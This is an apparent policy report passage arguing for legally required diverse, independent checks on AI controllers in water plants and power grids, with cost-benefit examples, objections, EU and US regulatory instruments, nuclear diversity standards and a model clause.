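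### The monoculture debate

Computer security experts have argued about the dangers of uniformity for more than 20 years. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared the dominance of Microsoft Windows to growing a single crop. Windows then accounted for 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States, so an attack that worked on one computer would work on most. They thought redundancy would offer little defence against such an attack.

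The researchers proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. The trade association that published their work had warned about Microsoft during the company's antitrust case, but it described the conclusions as the researchers' own.

Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied to Geer in *Monoculture*, a 2003 exchange in an IEEE magazine. He argued that companies have good reasons to standardise, because each extra platform raises the cost of buying, running and maintaining computers, and custom software has to work on every platform. He pointed out that the risk of one design defect grounding a whole fleet does not lead airlines to buy many types of aircraft.

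Businesses mostly agreed with Aucsmith. Three years after the report, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* found that they still expected diversification to cost more than it was worth. Bruce Schneier, who had worked on the report with Geer, told eWeek that the risk had grown. But Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, identified three flaws in the original argument:

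- Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and defences. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
- Diversity is expensive, and experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two.
- Two systems are little better than one, and an attacker can choose the weaker.

Rich (2010) similarly argued in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* that diversity lowers the risk of one catastrophic failure by adding places where something can fail.

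These objections are strong against a market-share limit but weaker against a check inside each plant. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each of two systems, and the two chances are independent. If breaking into either one is enough to do harm, as is often the case with computers on an office network, adding the second system raises the attacker's chance from 10% to 19%. If the attacker has to defeat both, as with an AI controller and a limiter that can block it, the chance falls to 1%.

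Aucsmith's airline example illustrates the same difference. An airline that buys only Airbus A320s to save on training and spare parts still has two kinds of flight-control computer in every plane. Likewise, 1,000 water plants could all use one AI model if each also had a check of a different kind. Under a 50% limit, half the plants could use one model and half another, with no check at any of them. The limit would reduce the number of towns that one fault could harm, but it would not protect any particular town.

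Schneier's point about local differences may also apply less to AI, because customers who rent a model over the internet can all receive the same update at the same time. Their sensors and safety limits still vary, though.

### What financial regulators fear

Financial regulators have given some of the clearest recent warnings about relying on the same models. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The article, which covers a speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), lists among the risks that firms with similar models could all react in the same way.

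In November 2026 the ECB published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that banks and asset managers could face shared risks even when they used AI for different tasks. Its recommendations included better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

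The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from the largest economies. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers about the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk, and urged financial institutions to make sure their critical outside providers were resilient (summarised in FSB, 2026). The FSB had earlier found dependence on outside providers and correlated behaviour in markets particularly hard to monitor, partly because data are scarce. Its draft guidance on AI covers concentration among suppliers, but the law firm Linklaters notes that the FSB does not intend the guidance as an international standard.

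The comparison with infrastructure has limits. In a market, similar models can cause harm without making a mistake, because a sensible decision to sell becomes dangerous when everyone makes it at once. Water plants do not affect one another in this way, but devices on a power grid can, for example if thousands of batteries start charging in the same minute because they all use the same price forecast.

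### Who pays for a failure, and who pays for the check?

Suppose the water plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a dosing failure that would cost $500 million in illness, deaths and lost business. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. A diverse check that prevents 60% of it saves $300,000 a year. If the check costs $100,000 a year, society gains a net $200,000 a year.

The utility may still refuse to buy it. If lawsuits, fines and repairs would leave the utility with only a tenth of the loss, the check saves it $30,000 a year, which is $70,000 less than the check costs. More generally, let p be the yearly chance of failure, L the loss, r the share of the expected loss that the check prevents, C its yearly cost and s the operator's share of the loss. The check is worthwhile for society but not for the operator when

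$$s\,r\,p\,L < C < r\,p\,L$$

In the example, a legal requirement makes sense for any check that costs between $30,000 and $300,000 a year. The utility would buy a cheaper check without a law, and a more expensive one would be a waste of money. A utility that bore more than a third of the loss would buy the $100,000 check without being required to.

#### Do operators really escape most of the cost?

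Gorelick (2024) reported that insurance would not cover the vast majority of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage. The chief executive of Parametrix estimated that it would cover $1.5 billion to $3 billion of a possible $15 billion. These figures are often cited as proof that outages cost more than anyone has insured, but an uninsured company still bears its own losses and so has a reason to prevent the next outage. It escapes the losses of stranded passengers and of patients whose operations it postpones.

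The supplier's incentives are a clearer problem. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited CrowdStrike's liability to single-digit millions. If they were right, CrowdStrike would bear less than 2% of the loss.

Theory also supports the premise. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off, because the organisations' errors coincide. A utility that chooses the most popular model has no reason to consider the harm to other towns when their utilities fail at the same time.

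One tenth is only a guess at a water utility's share of the loss, which depends on who owns the utility and on local law. The guess is plausible because customers cannot switch to another supplier, and their families, employers and insurers would pay much of the cost of an outbreak.

#### How fragile is the benefit?

The benefit depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. Each row below changes one figure in the example and keeps the cost at $100,000 a year.

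| Change | Expected loss prevented each year | Net gain to society each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| A failure costs $2 billion | $1.2 million | $1.1 million |
| The check prevents only 15% of the loss because it shares a sensor with the AI system | $75,000 | −$25,000 |
| The chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 | $30,000 | −$70,000 |

With the other figures unchanged, the check pays for itself only if the chance of failure is above 1 in 3,000 a year. False alarms also cause harm, which can cancel the benefit. A check is therefore plausibly worth its cost for systems whose failure could hurt thousands of people, but not for every AI tool in a utility. A law that regulated maintenance forecasts as strictly as dosing controllers would probably cost more than it saved.

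### Objections to a mandate

#### Added complexity

A second system adds parts to maintain and ways to fail. This is a good argument against requiring a small utility to run two large AI models, but a weaker one against requiring a simple limiter. A rule could therefore favour the simplest check that protects against the danger.

#### Too few independent suppliers

The check can be a formula, a relay or a different sensor, and many firms make those. If it had to be another large model, the law could require something that the market does not sell, because only a handful of companies train the leading models and their models share many errors. More varied models are also possible. *Monoculture Robust Learning* points to research in which many equally accurate models disagree about individual cases, although standard training seldom produces that variety unless developers aim for it.

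A more serious version of this objection is that the mandate could create a monoculture. CrowdStrike's product was a check that companies had installed to protect their computers. If a law made 1,000 water plants buy a limiter and one supplier sold most of them, a single faulty update could halt dosing in hundreds of towns. A regulator would have to monitor concentration in the markets for both checks and AI.

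#### Slower security updates

Two systems need two sets of security updates, and a regulator might want to approve each change. Infrastructure operators already update slowly. Geer and colleagues noted that reliability matters too much to operators for them to patch casually, and that the fix for the flaw the Slammer worm exploited was six months old when the worm struck. Ghanem argues that engineers should measure independence again whenever a model changes, which would make updating harder still.

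Quick updates can also cause outages, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. A utility with two different systems can update one while the other keeps the plant safe, and a limiter with no internet connection needs few urgent updates. An exception for emergency fixes, with a test required within a fixed number of days, would cover most of the remaining urgent updates.

#### Box-ticking

Utilities could buy the cheapest device that satisfies the inspector. Thapa and colleagues list compliance-driven practices that fail to improve security as one of the existing weaknesses of infrastructure governance. The usual remedy is to require evidence of performance, such as a test in which both systems process readings from past floods.

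Such tests could expose two systems that often fail together, but could not prove that two systems almost never do. If two systems never fail together in n independent tests, the regulator can be 95% confident only that their joint failure rate is below about 3/n. With 300 independent flood readings, that limit is 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 independent readings, and readings from the same flood are not independent.

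#### False confidence

People may take less care when they believe that a second system will catch their mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think it secure. In the cost example, suppose the utility relaxes its testing because it has a check, and the AI system's chance of failure doubles. The check still lets through 40% of failures, but there are now twice as many, so the total falls by only 20%. That saves $100,000 a year, which is what the check costs.

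This danger applies to any safety device, yet people still benefit from seat belts and smoke alarms. Ghanem also describes research in which people monitoring automation became complacent when it was consistently reliable and paid attention again when its reliability varied. A utility could apply this finding by inserting fake faults into drills and recording who notices them.

#### Manual fallback as a cheaper option

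Staff who can dose by hand may provide much of the protection for less money. Suppose regular drills cost $40,000 a year and prevent 30% of the expected loss, or $150,000, for a net gain of $110,000. If the diverse check prevents 60% of the remaining $350,000, it saves a further $210,000 and is still worth its $100,000 cost. The check would stop being worthwhile only if the drills prevented more than two thirds of the loss.

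Drills are unlikely to achieve that, because staff can take over only after somebody notices the problem. Ghanem recalls the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paradox from the 1980s that the more reliable automation becomes, the less practice people have when they need to take control. Manual fallback is therefore a sensible first thing for a water plant to buy, but it is a poor substitute for a check and of little use when a grid has to respond within seconds.

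### Who wants a mandate, and who prefers something weaker?

Few people have proposed a legal duty of diversity for AI, and the existing proposals mostly concern other fields. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, Meng and Chen (2026) favour mandatory model diversity for major financial firms. They rely on simulations, however, and acknowledge a caution from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that such mandates could backfire. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting errors, suggests that when several organisations use AI to assess the same risks, regulators might mandate diversity assessments, which would measure diversity but not require it.

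*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests subsidies for AI systems that differ from the mainstream, and possible limits on any single model's dominance. Ghanem wants the system that checks software to differ from the one that builds it "as a matter of course", but as a design rule rather than a law. None of these proposals would require a diverse, independent check on an AI system that runs a water plant or a power grid.

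Weaker measures have broader support. CISA and the FSB have chosen guidance. Thapa and colleagues want policymakers to define what evidence of safety operators need, set purchasing standards and specify when operators must report incidents. Guidance is quick to revise and suits a young technology, but it does not change operators' financial incentives. The utility in the example would still lose $70,000 a year if it followed voluntary advice to buy the check.

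Liability would give the water utility more reason to buy the check. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued for holding AI developers strictly liable for some kinds of harm, with punitive damages to cover risks too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. If the utility had to pay for the whole $500 million loss, it would buy the check without any rule about diversity, and it could choose the method itself. However, a utility cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. If that comes to $100 million, the check saves it only $60,000 a year, which is less than the check costs, so it would still not buy it. In this example, liability would be enough only for a utility that could pay about $167 million or more. Compulsory insurance could cover the shortfall if insurers could price a risk with almost no history.

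Performance targets let operators choose how to achieve a required result. American grid regulators take this approach to security, and the nuclear industry's trade association has asked for more of it. It works well when a regulator can measure the result continuously, as with the chlorine in treated water, but badly for rare failures, because a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year will probably run for decades without one. The regulator would have to rely instead on a calculated failure rate, which depends on how often the AI system and its backup fail together.

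Weaker measures could therefore be enough for a wealthy operator, or for a danger that instruments detect in time. They are least convincing for a utility that could not pay for the harm it caused and whose AI system might fail only once in several centuries. Operators have not yet had a detailed rule to criticise because there are few proposals for such cases, but that scarcity doesn't show that a mandate is a bad idea.

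## Which legal instruments could require it?

A government would not always need a new statute to impose a full mandate. Officials in the EU and the United States could create part of the mandate under existing powers, and a licence could impose all of it on a single plant. Under any instrument, the rule would also have to define how different a check must be.

### Outside assessment under Article 43(6)

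The AI Act lets suppliers of infrastructure AI assess their own systems, but the European Commission can change this with a delegated act, a binding rule it makes under powers granted by a law. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require a notified body to assess any system in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

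The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the July amendments, gives the timetable. The European Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. A delegated act takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. To have outside assessment in place on 2 December 2027, when the infrastructure duties start, the Commission would have to adopt its act by early September 2027, or by early June to allow for an extension. It would also need a second delegated act, because the list of AI types for which states can designate notified bodies has no entry for infrastructure.

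Lack of evidence is a bigger obstacle than procedure. No infrastructure supplier has to use self-assessment before December 2027, so until then the Commission will have almost no record of whether it works. A cautious Commission might wait until 2028 or later.

At the water plant, a notified body would examine the supplier's quality management and the controller's technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body can see the training and test data where relevant, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the supplier's. It can examine the model only after all other reasonable means have failed. The body would have a fair chance of noticing the gap in the training records, and could refuse a certificate until the supplier retrained the model.

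This would make the check independent but not diverse. The notified body would judge the controller against the Act's existing requirements, and Article 15 makes redundancy optional. Article 43(6) lets the Commission change who carries out the assessment but not what the system must do, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 15 to make a diverse backup compulsory.

The assessment would not be diverse either, because the supplier must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. This discourages suppliers from seeking out a lenient body, but it also prevents two bodies from assessing the same application in parallel by different methods.

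### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards supply technical detail that the Act leaves out. The European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and Commission guidance lists robustness and human oversight among the subjects requested. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. Authorities then presume that a supplier who follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements.

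A robustness standard could call for a fallback that uses a different method and its own sensors wherever AI controls a hazardous process. Many suppliers would probably follow it, because that is the easiest way to show that they meet the law. Suppliers could still prove compliance in another way, though, so the standard would not be a mandate. The Commission might also refuse to cite a standard that made an optional measure in Article 15 compulsory.

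The drafts so far leave important choices to the provider. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on overriding the AI, moving it to a safe state and handling cases where no person could intervene in time. All three matter for a dosing controller. The draft's only section on reviewer independence concerns remote biometric identification.

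The Luxembourg government's *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026) lists planned guidance on risk management in critical digital infrastructure, but no similar guidance for water or energy.

Standards also take years. The European Commission made its request in May 2023 and announced the first citation, of a standard on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Public consultation on that draft had begun about a year earlier. The robustness project started only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN. If robustness also took about a year from consultation to citation, consultation would have to begin around the end of 2026 for the standard to be cited before the infrastructure duties start.

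A shortcut in the approval of European AI standards could make it harder to add a diversity requirement. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that draft AI standards can skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. The committee then deals with the comments in the next edition, so a water engineer who asked for a diverse fallback during the consultation might wait years for an answer. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

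### An order from the US energy regulator

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC order NERC to submit a reliability standard on a specific matter. FERC cannot write the standard itself, but it can approve NERC's draft or send it back.

The 2026 reliability standards for data centres show how quickly mandatory standards can be developed. FERC issued its order in July (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*), and the drafts had passed their final ballot by 15 October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They still needed approval from NERC's board and from FERC, and the filing to FERC was planned for November.

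These standards would apply to computing facilities of 50 megawatts or more that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or above. They treat those facilities as electrical loads, since a large load that suddenly disconnects can disturb the grid whether it was training a language model or mining cryptocurrency. They do not require checks on AI decisions, and they would not cover an AI assistant that recommends switching actions from a small server in a control room.

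FERC could use the same procedure for that assistant by directing NERC to require a separate power-flow calculation before anyone acts on an AI system's switching advice. A team outside the AI project would run the calculation using separate data. Such a standard could meet all four conditions for the high-voltage grid, but Section 215 does not cover local distribution lines or water plants.

Three months from order to final ballot is also unusually quick. In 2016 NERC began the project that led to its virtualisation standards, and FERC approved them in 2026. Grid companies vote on the drafts, and they ranked attacks on AI tools low in NERC's survey of risks. FERC would have to persuade or overrule them without a major accident to cite.

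### Licences, contracts, insurance and legal protection

#### Licence conditions

A regulator can impose a full mandate on one plant through that plant's licence. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* lists laws, regulations, licences and orders as the few places where the agency states binding requirements. Some water regulators have similar powers. Ontario licenses municipal drinking water systems, and many American states must approve a significant change in treatment before a utility makes it.

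A regulator could therefore approve the chlorine controller on condition that a separate body runs a diverse check. This could take months rather than years. But the regulator would have to repeat this for every plant, and an official in the next district might accept a second copy of the model as the check. A utility could also appeal if the statute gave the regulator no clear power to set the condition.

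#### Public procurement

A town that buys a dosing controller can put its requirements in the tender. It could split the purchase into two lots, one for the controller and one for the check, and bar any bidder from winning both. EU procurement law allows buyers to limit how many lots one bidder can win.

This contract term could be in place after a single tender, but only the town could enforce it. If the check proved expensive or raised too many alarms, the town could agree to drop it without telling the people who drink the water. A law requiring every public buyer to include the term would solve this for public utilities, but not for private ones.

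#### Insurance

An insurer could refuse to pay for a dosing accident if the utility had disconnected its limiter. Insurers also have reason to care about common-cause failures, since one faulty model could lead to claims from hundreds of plants at once. But excluding AI accidents from the policy would be cheaper for the insurer than inspecting limiters. A utility can also go uninsured unless the law requires cover.

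#### Legal protection

A legislature could offer protection from lawsuits to operators that adopt diverse checks. Ohio has had a similar law for cybersecurity since 2018, which gives a business a defence against some claims after a data breach if its security programme follows a recognised framework.

The earlier cost example suggests that this would change few decisions. Even complete immunity could save that utility only $50,000 a year, its share of the expected loss, which is half the cost of the check. Immunity would change the decision only for utilities that bear between a fifth and a third of the loss, because those that bear more would buy the check anyway. It would also take away the claims of people who fell ill despite the check.

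The table compares the seven instruments.

| Instrument | Who acts | Likely time | Conditions it could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43(6) | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | About a year once it has evidence | All except diversity |
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, then the European Commission | Several years | All except being legally binding |
| FERC order | FERC and NERC | Months to years | All four, on the high-voltage grid |
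| Licence condition | The sector's regulator | Months for each plant | All four, for one operator |
| Procurement term | The public buyer | One tender | Independence and diversity, but only by contract |
| Insurance condition | The insurer | The next renewal | Independence and diversity, if the operator wants cover |
| Legal protection | The legislature | A year or more | Independence and diversity, if the operator wants protection |

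### How can a rule define "different enough"?

If a rule required only a "diverse" check, the utility and the regulator would be left to argue about what "diverse" meant. Nuclear engineers have tried to be more precise in two ways, by naming the differences between the systems and by scoring them. A third option is to set a target for how well the systems work together.

#### Naming the differences

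In 1994 the NRC published NUREG/CR-6303, a method for finding common-cause weaknesses in reactor protection systems. It names six kinds of diversity:

- **Design:** different approaches to the same problem.
- **Equipment:** different products or manufacturers.
- **Function:** different physical actions with the same protective effect.
- **People:** different teams to design, build and test the systems.
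- **Signals:** different measurements to detect the same danger.
- **Software:** different programs.

A regulator could check most of these from design documents and a list of parts. But the method did not specify which combinations were sufficient. The NRC found that plant owners typically relied on human diversity because it carried the least regulatory uncertainty. Human diversity is weak protection on its own. Different people wrote the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and some still failed on the same inputs.

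The list also predates modern AI, so it omits training data and base models (general models that companies adapt for particular uses). Two dosing controllers could have different makers, teams and programs but still be trained on the same ten years of records.

#### Scoring the differences

NUREG/CR-7007, published in 2010, examined how much diversity is enough. It studied nine nuclear plants and several other industries, and grouped the combinations it found into three strategies. The first uses fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment. The second uses different approaches within one technology, such as ordinary processors and programmable chips. The third uses variations of one approach, such as two makes of processor.

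At the water plant, a hardwired limiter would fit the first strategy, and a second neural network on a different processor would fit the third at best.

The report also includes a method for measuring diversity. The NRC warns that this method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the only justification for a design. To benchmark it, researchers would have to compare the scores of many pairs of systems with how often each pair fails together. Tieman and Markou did something like this for language models, but nobody seems to have done it for industrial controllers.

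A supplier could exploit a scoring scheme. Suppose a check needs six points. A different method earns four, separate sensors and different training data earn three each, a different company and a separate team earn two each, and a different programming language and processor earn one each. A second neural network trained on the same records could get six points by coming from a different company and a separate team and using a different language and processor. It would pass, then underdose in the flood just as the first one did. A rule can prevent this by making the most important differences compulsory, so that suppliers cannot substitute several minor ones.

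#### Setting a performance target

A regulator could instead set a maximum rate at which the AI system and its check may fail together. This leaves engineers free to choose the design and measures what the public cares about. But it does not require diversity. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, a supplier could claim that its controller alone was that reliable and needed no check.

It would be better to set a minimum share of the AI system's dangerous doses that the check must catch. This also takes less testing. If a check catches a share q of dangerous doses, the chance that it catches all n in a test is qⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true share is above q, the regulator needs a perfect result on

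$$n \geq \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(q)}$$

independent dangerous doses. That is 29 for a share of 90% and 299 for 99%, compared with the 30,000 readings needed to show a joint failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

A utility could still cheat by choosing easy errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, or by tuning the check to a test it had seen before. A check that blocked every dose would also get a perfect result. The regulator therefore has to choose the test readings, keep them secret and limit false alarms. Testers may also struggle to find 29 real errors if the controller is good, and planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones.

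### A model clause for the water plant

The clause below combines compulsory differences with a performance test:

1. A utility may let a trained model set a chemical dose only while a separate check can replace that dose and keep the treated water within safe limits set by the regulator.
2. The check must have its own sensors and use a method that does not depend on a trained model. If the regulator agrees that no such method exists, the check may use a model that shares neither a base model nor training records with the AI system.
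3. The check must be able to work for 72 hours without any computer, network or outside service that the AI system uses.
4. The body that runs the check must have its own technical staff and a protected budget. It must not answer to the AI supplier or to the managers of the AI project, and nobody else may change the check's settings.
5. Before start-up, every year and after any significant change, that body must show that the water stays safe when the AI system orders the most harmful dose the pump can deliver. It must repeat the test with each component that both systems use broken or giving false information. The check must also meet the regulator's limits for missed dangers and false alarms on readings that the regulator chooses.

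This would be a full mandate if it were a regulation or a licence condition. Paragraph 5 draws on nuclear practice. The NRC considers that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a common-cause failure is, but that engineers can analyse its effects. The test is likewise to assume that the AI system has failed and check whether the water is still safe.

Paragraph 4 is probably the most expensive part, since a small town cannot easily pay for a second technical team. Several towns could share a team, provided they did not all install the same limiter and update it on the same day.

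In the EU, the words "trained model" could also cause a legal problem. According to the AI Act's first recital, the Act prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless it authorises them. A national water law covering every automatic dosing system would be easier to defend, but it would also burden plants that use simple conventional controllers.

#### Two products built on one base model

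Suppose the utility buys its controller from one company and a checker from another, but both companies adapted the same openly available model. The pair would satisfy a rule that only required different suppliers. It fails the clause because a chemical formula can do the checker's job without a trained model. If no such method existed, the pair would still fail because both products share a base model.

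The regulator would first have to discover that systems share a base model, and a supplier might treat its base model as a trade secret. The amended EU AI Act will help if the controller counts as high-risk. From December 2027, the controller's supplier must have a written agreement with the company that provides the underlying model, specifying the information the supplier needs to comply with the Act. A regulator could go further and treat any undisclosed base model as shared.

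Disclosure would not be enough on its own. The Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues compared made almost identical mistakes despite having no known connection. The test in paragraph 5 might expose such a pair. The term "base model" also needs a limit. Many models are trained partly on text that other models generated, so a strict reading could disqualify almost every pair of language models. A workable rule might count shared model weights and plant records, ignore shared public text, and rely on the test to find what that misses.

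#### One cloud provider for the AI and its checker

Suppose the controller and a formula-based checker come from unrelated companies but run on the same cloud provider's computers. The clause prohibits this arrangement if the checker cannot work without the provider, even if the companies use separate accounts in different regions. The utility could comply by running the checker's formula on a small controller beside the pump.

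Two cloud providers can also share a hidden dependency, such as a service for signing in or routing traffic. A list of suppliers might not reveal it, but disconnecting the plant from the internet for 72 hours would show whether the check could work without that service.

This does not show that the check is safe while it is connected. If staff send new limits through the same cloud, a fault or an intruder there could raise the limit and corrupt the AI system's doses on the same day. Paragraph 5 requires a test with false information from the cloud, which should reveal the problem. The simplest remedy is a limiter that accepts no remote commands, so that someone has to visit the plant to change a limit.
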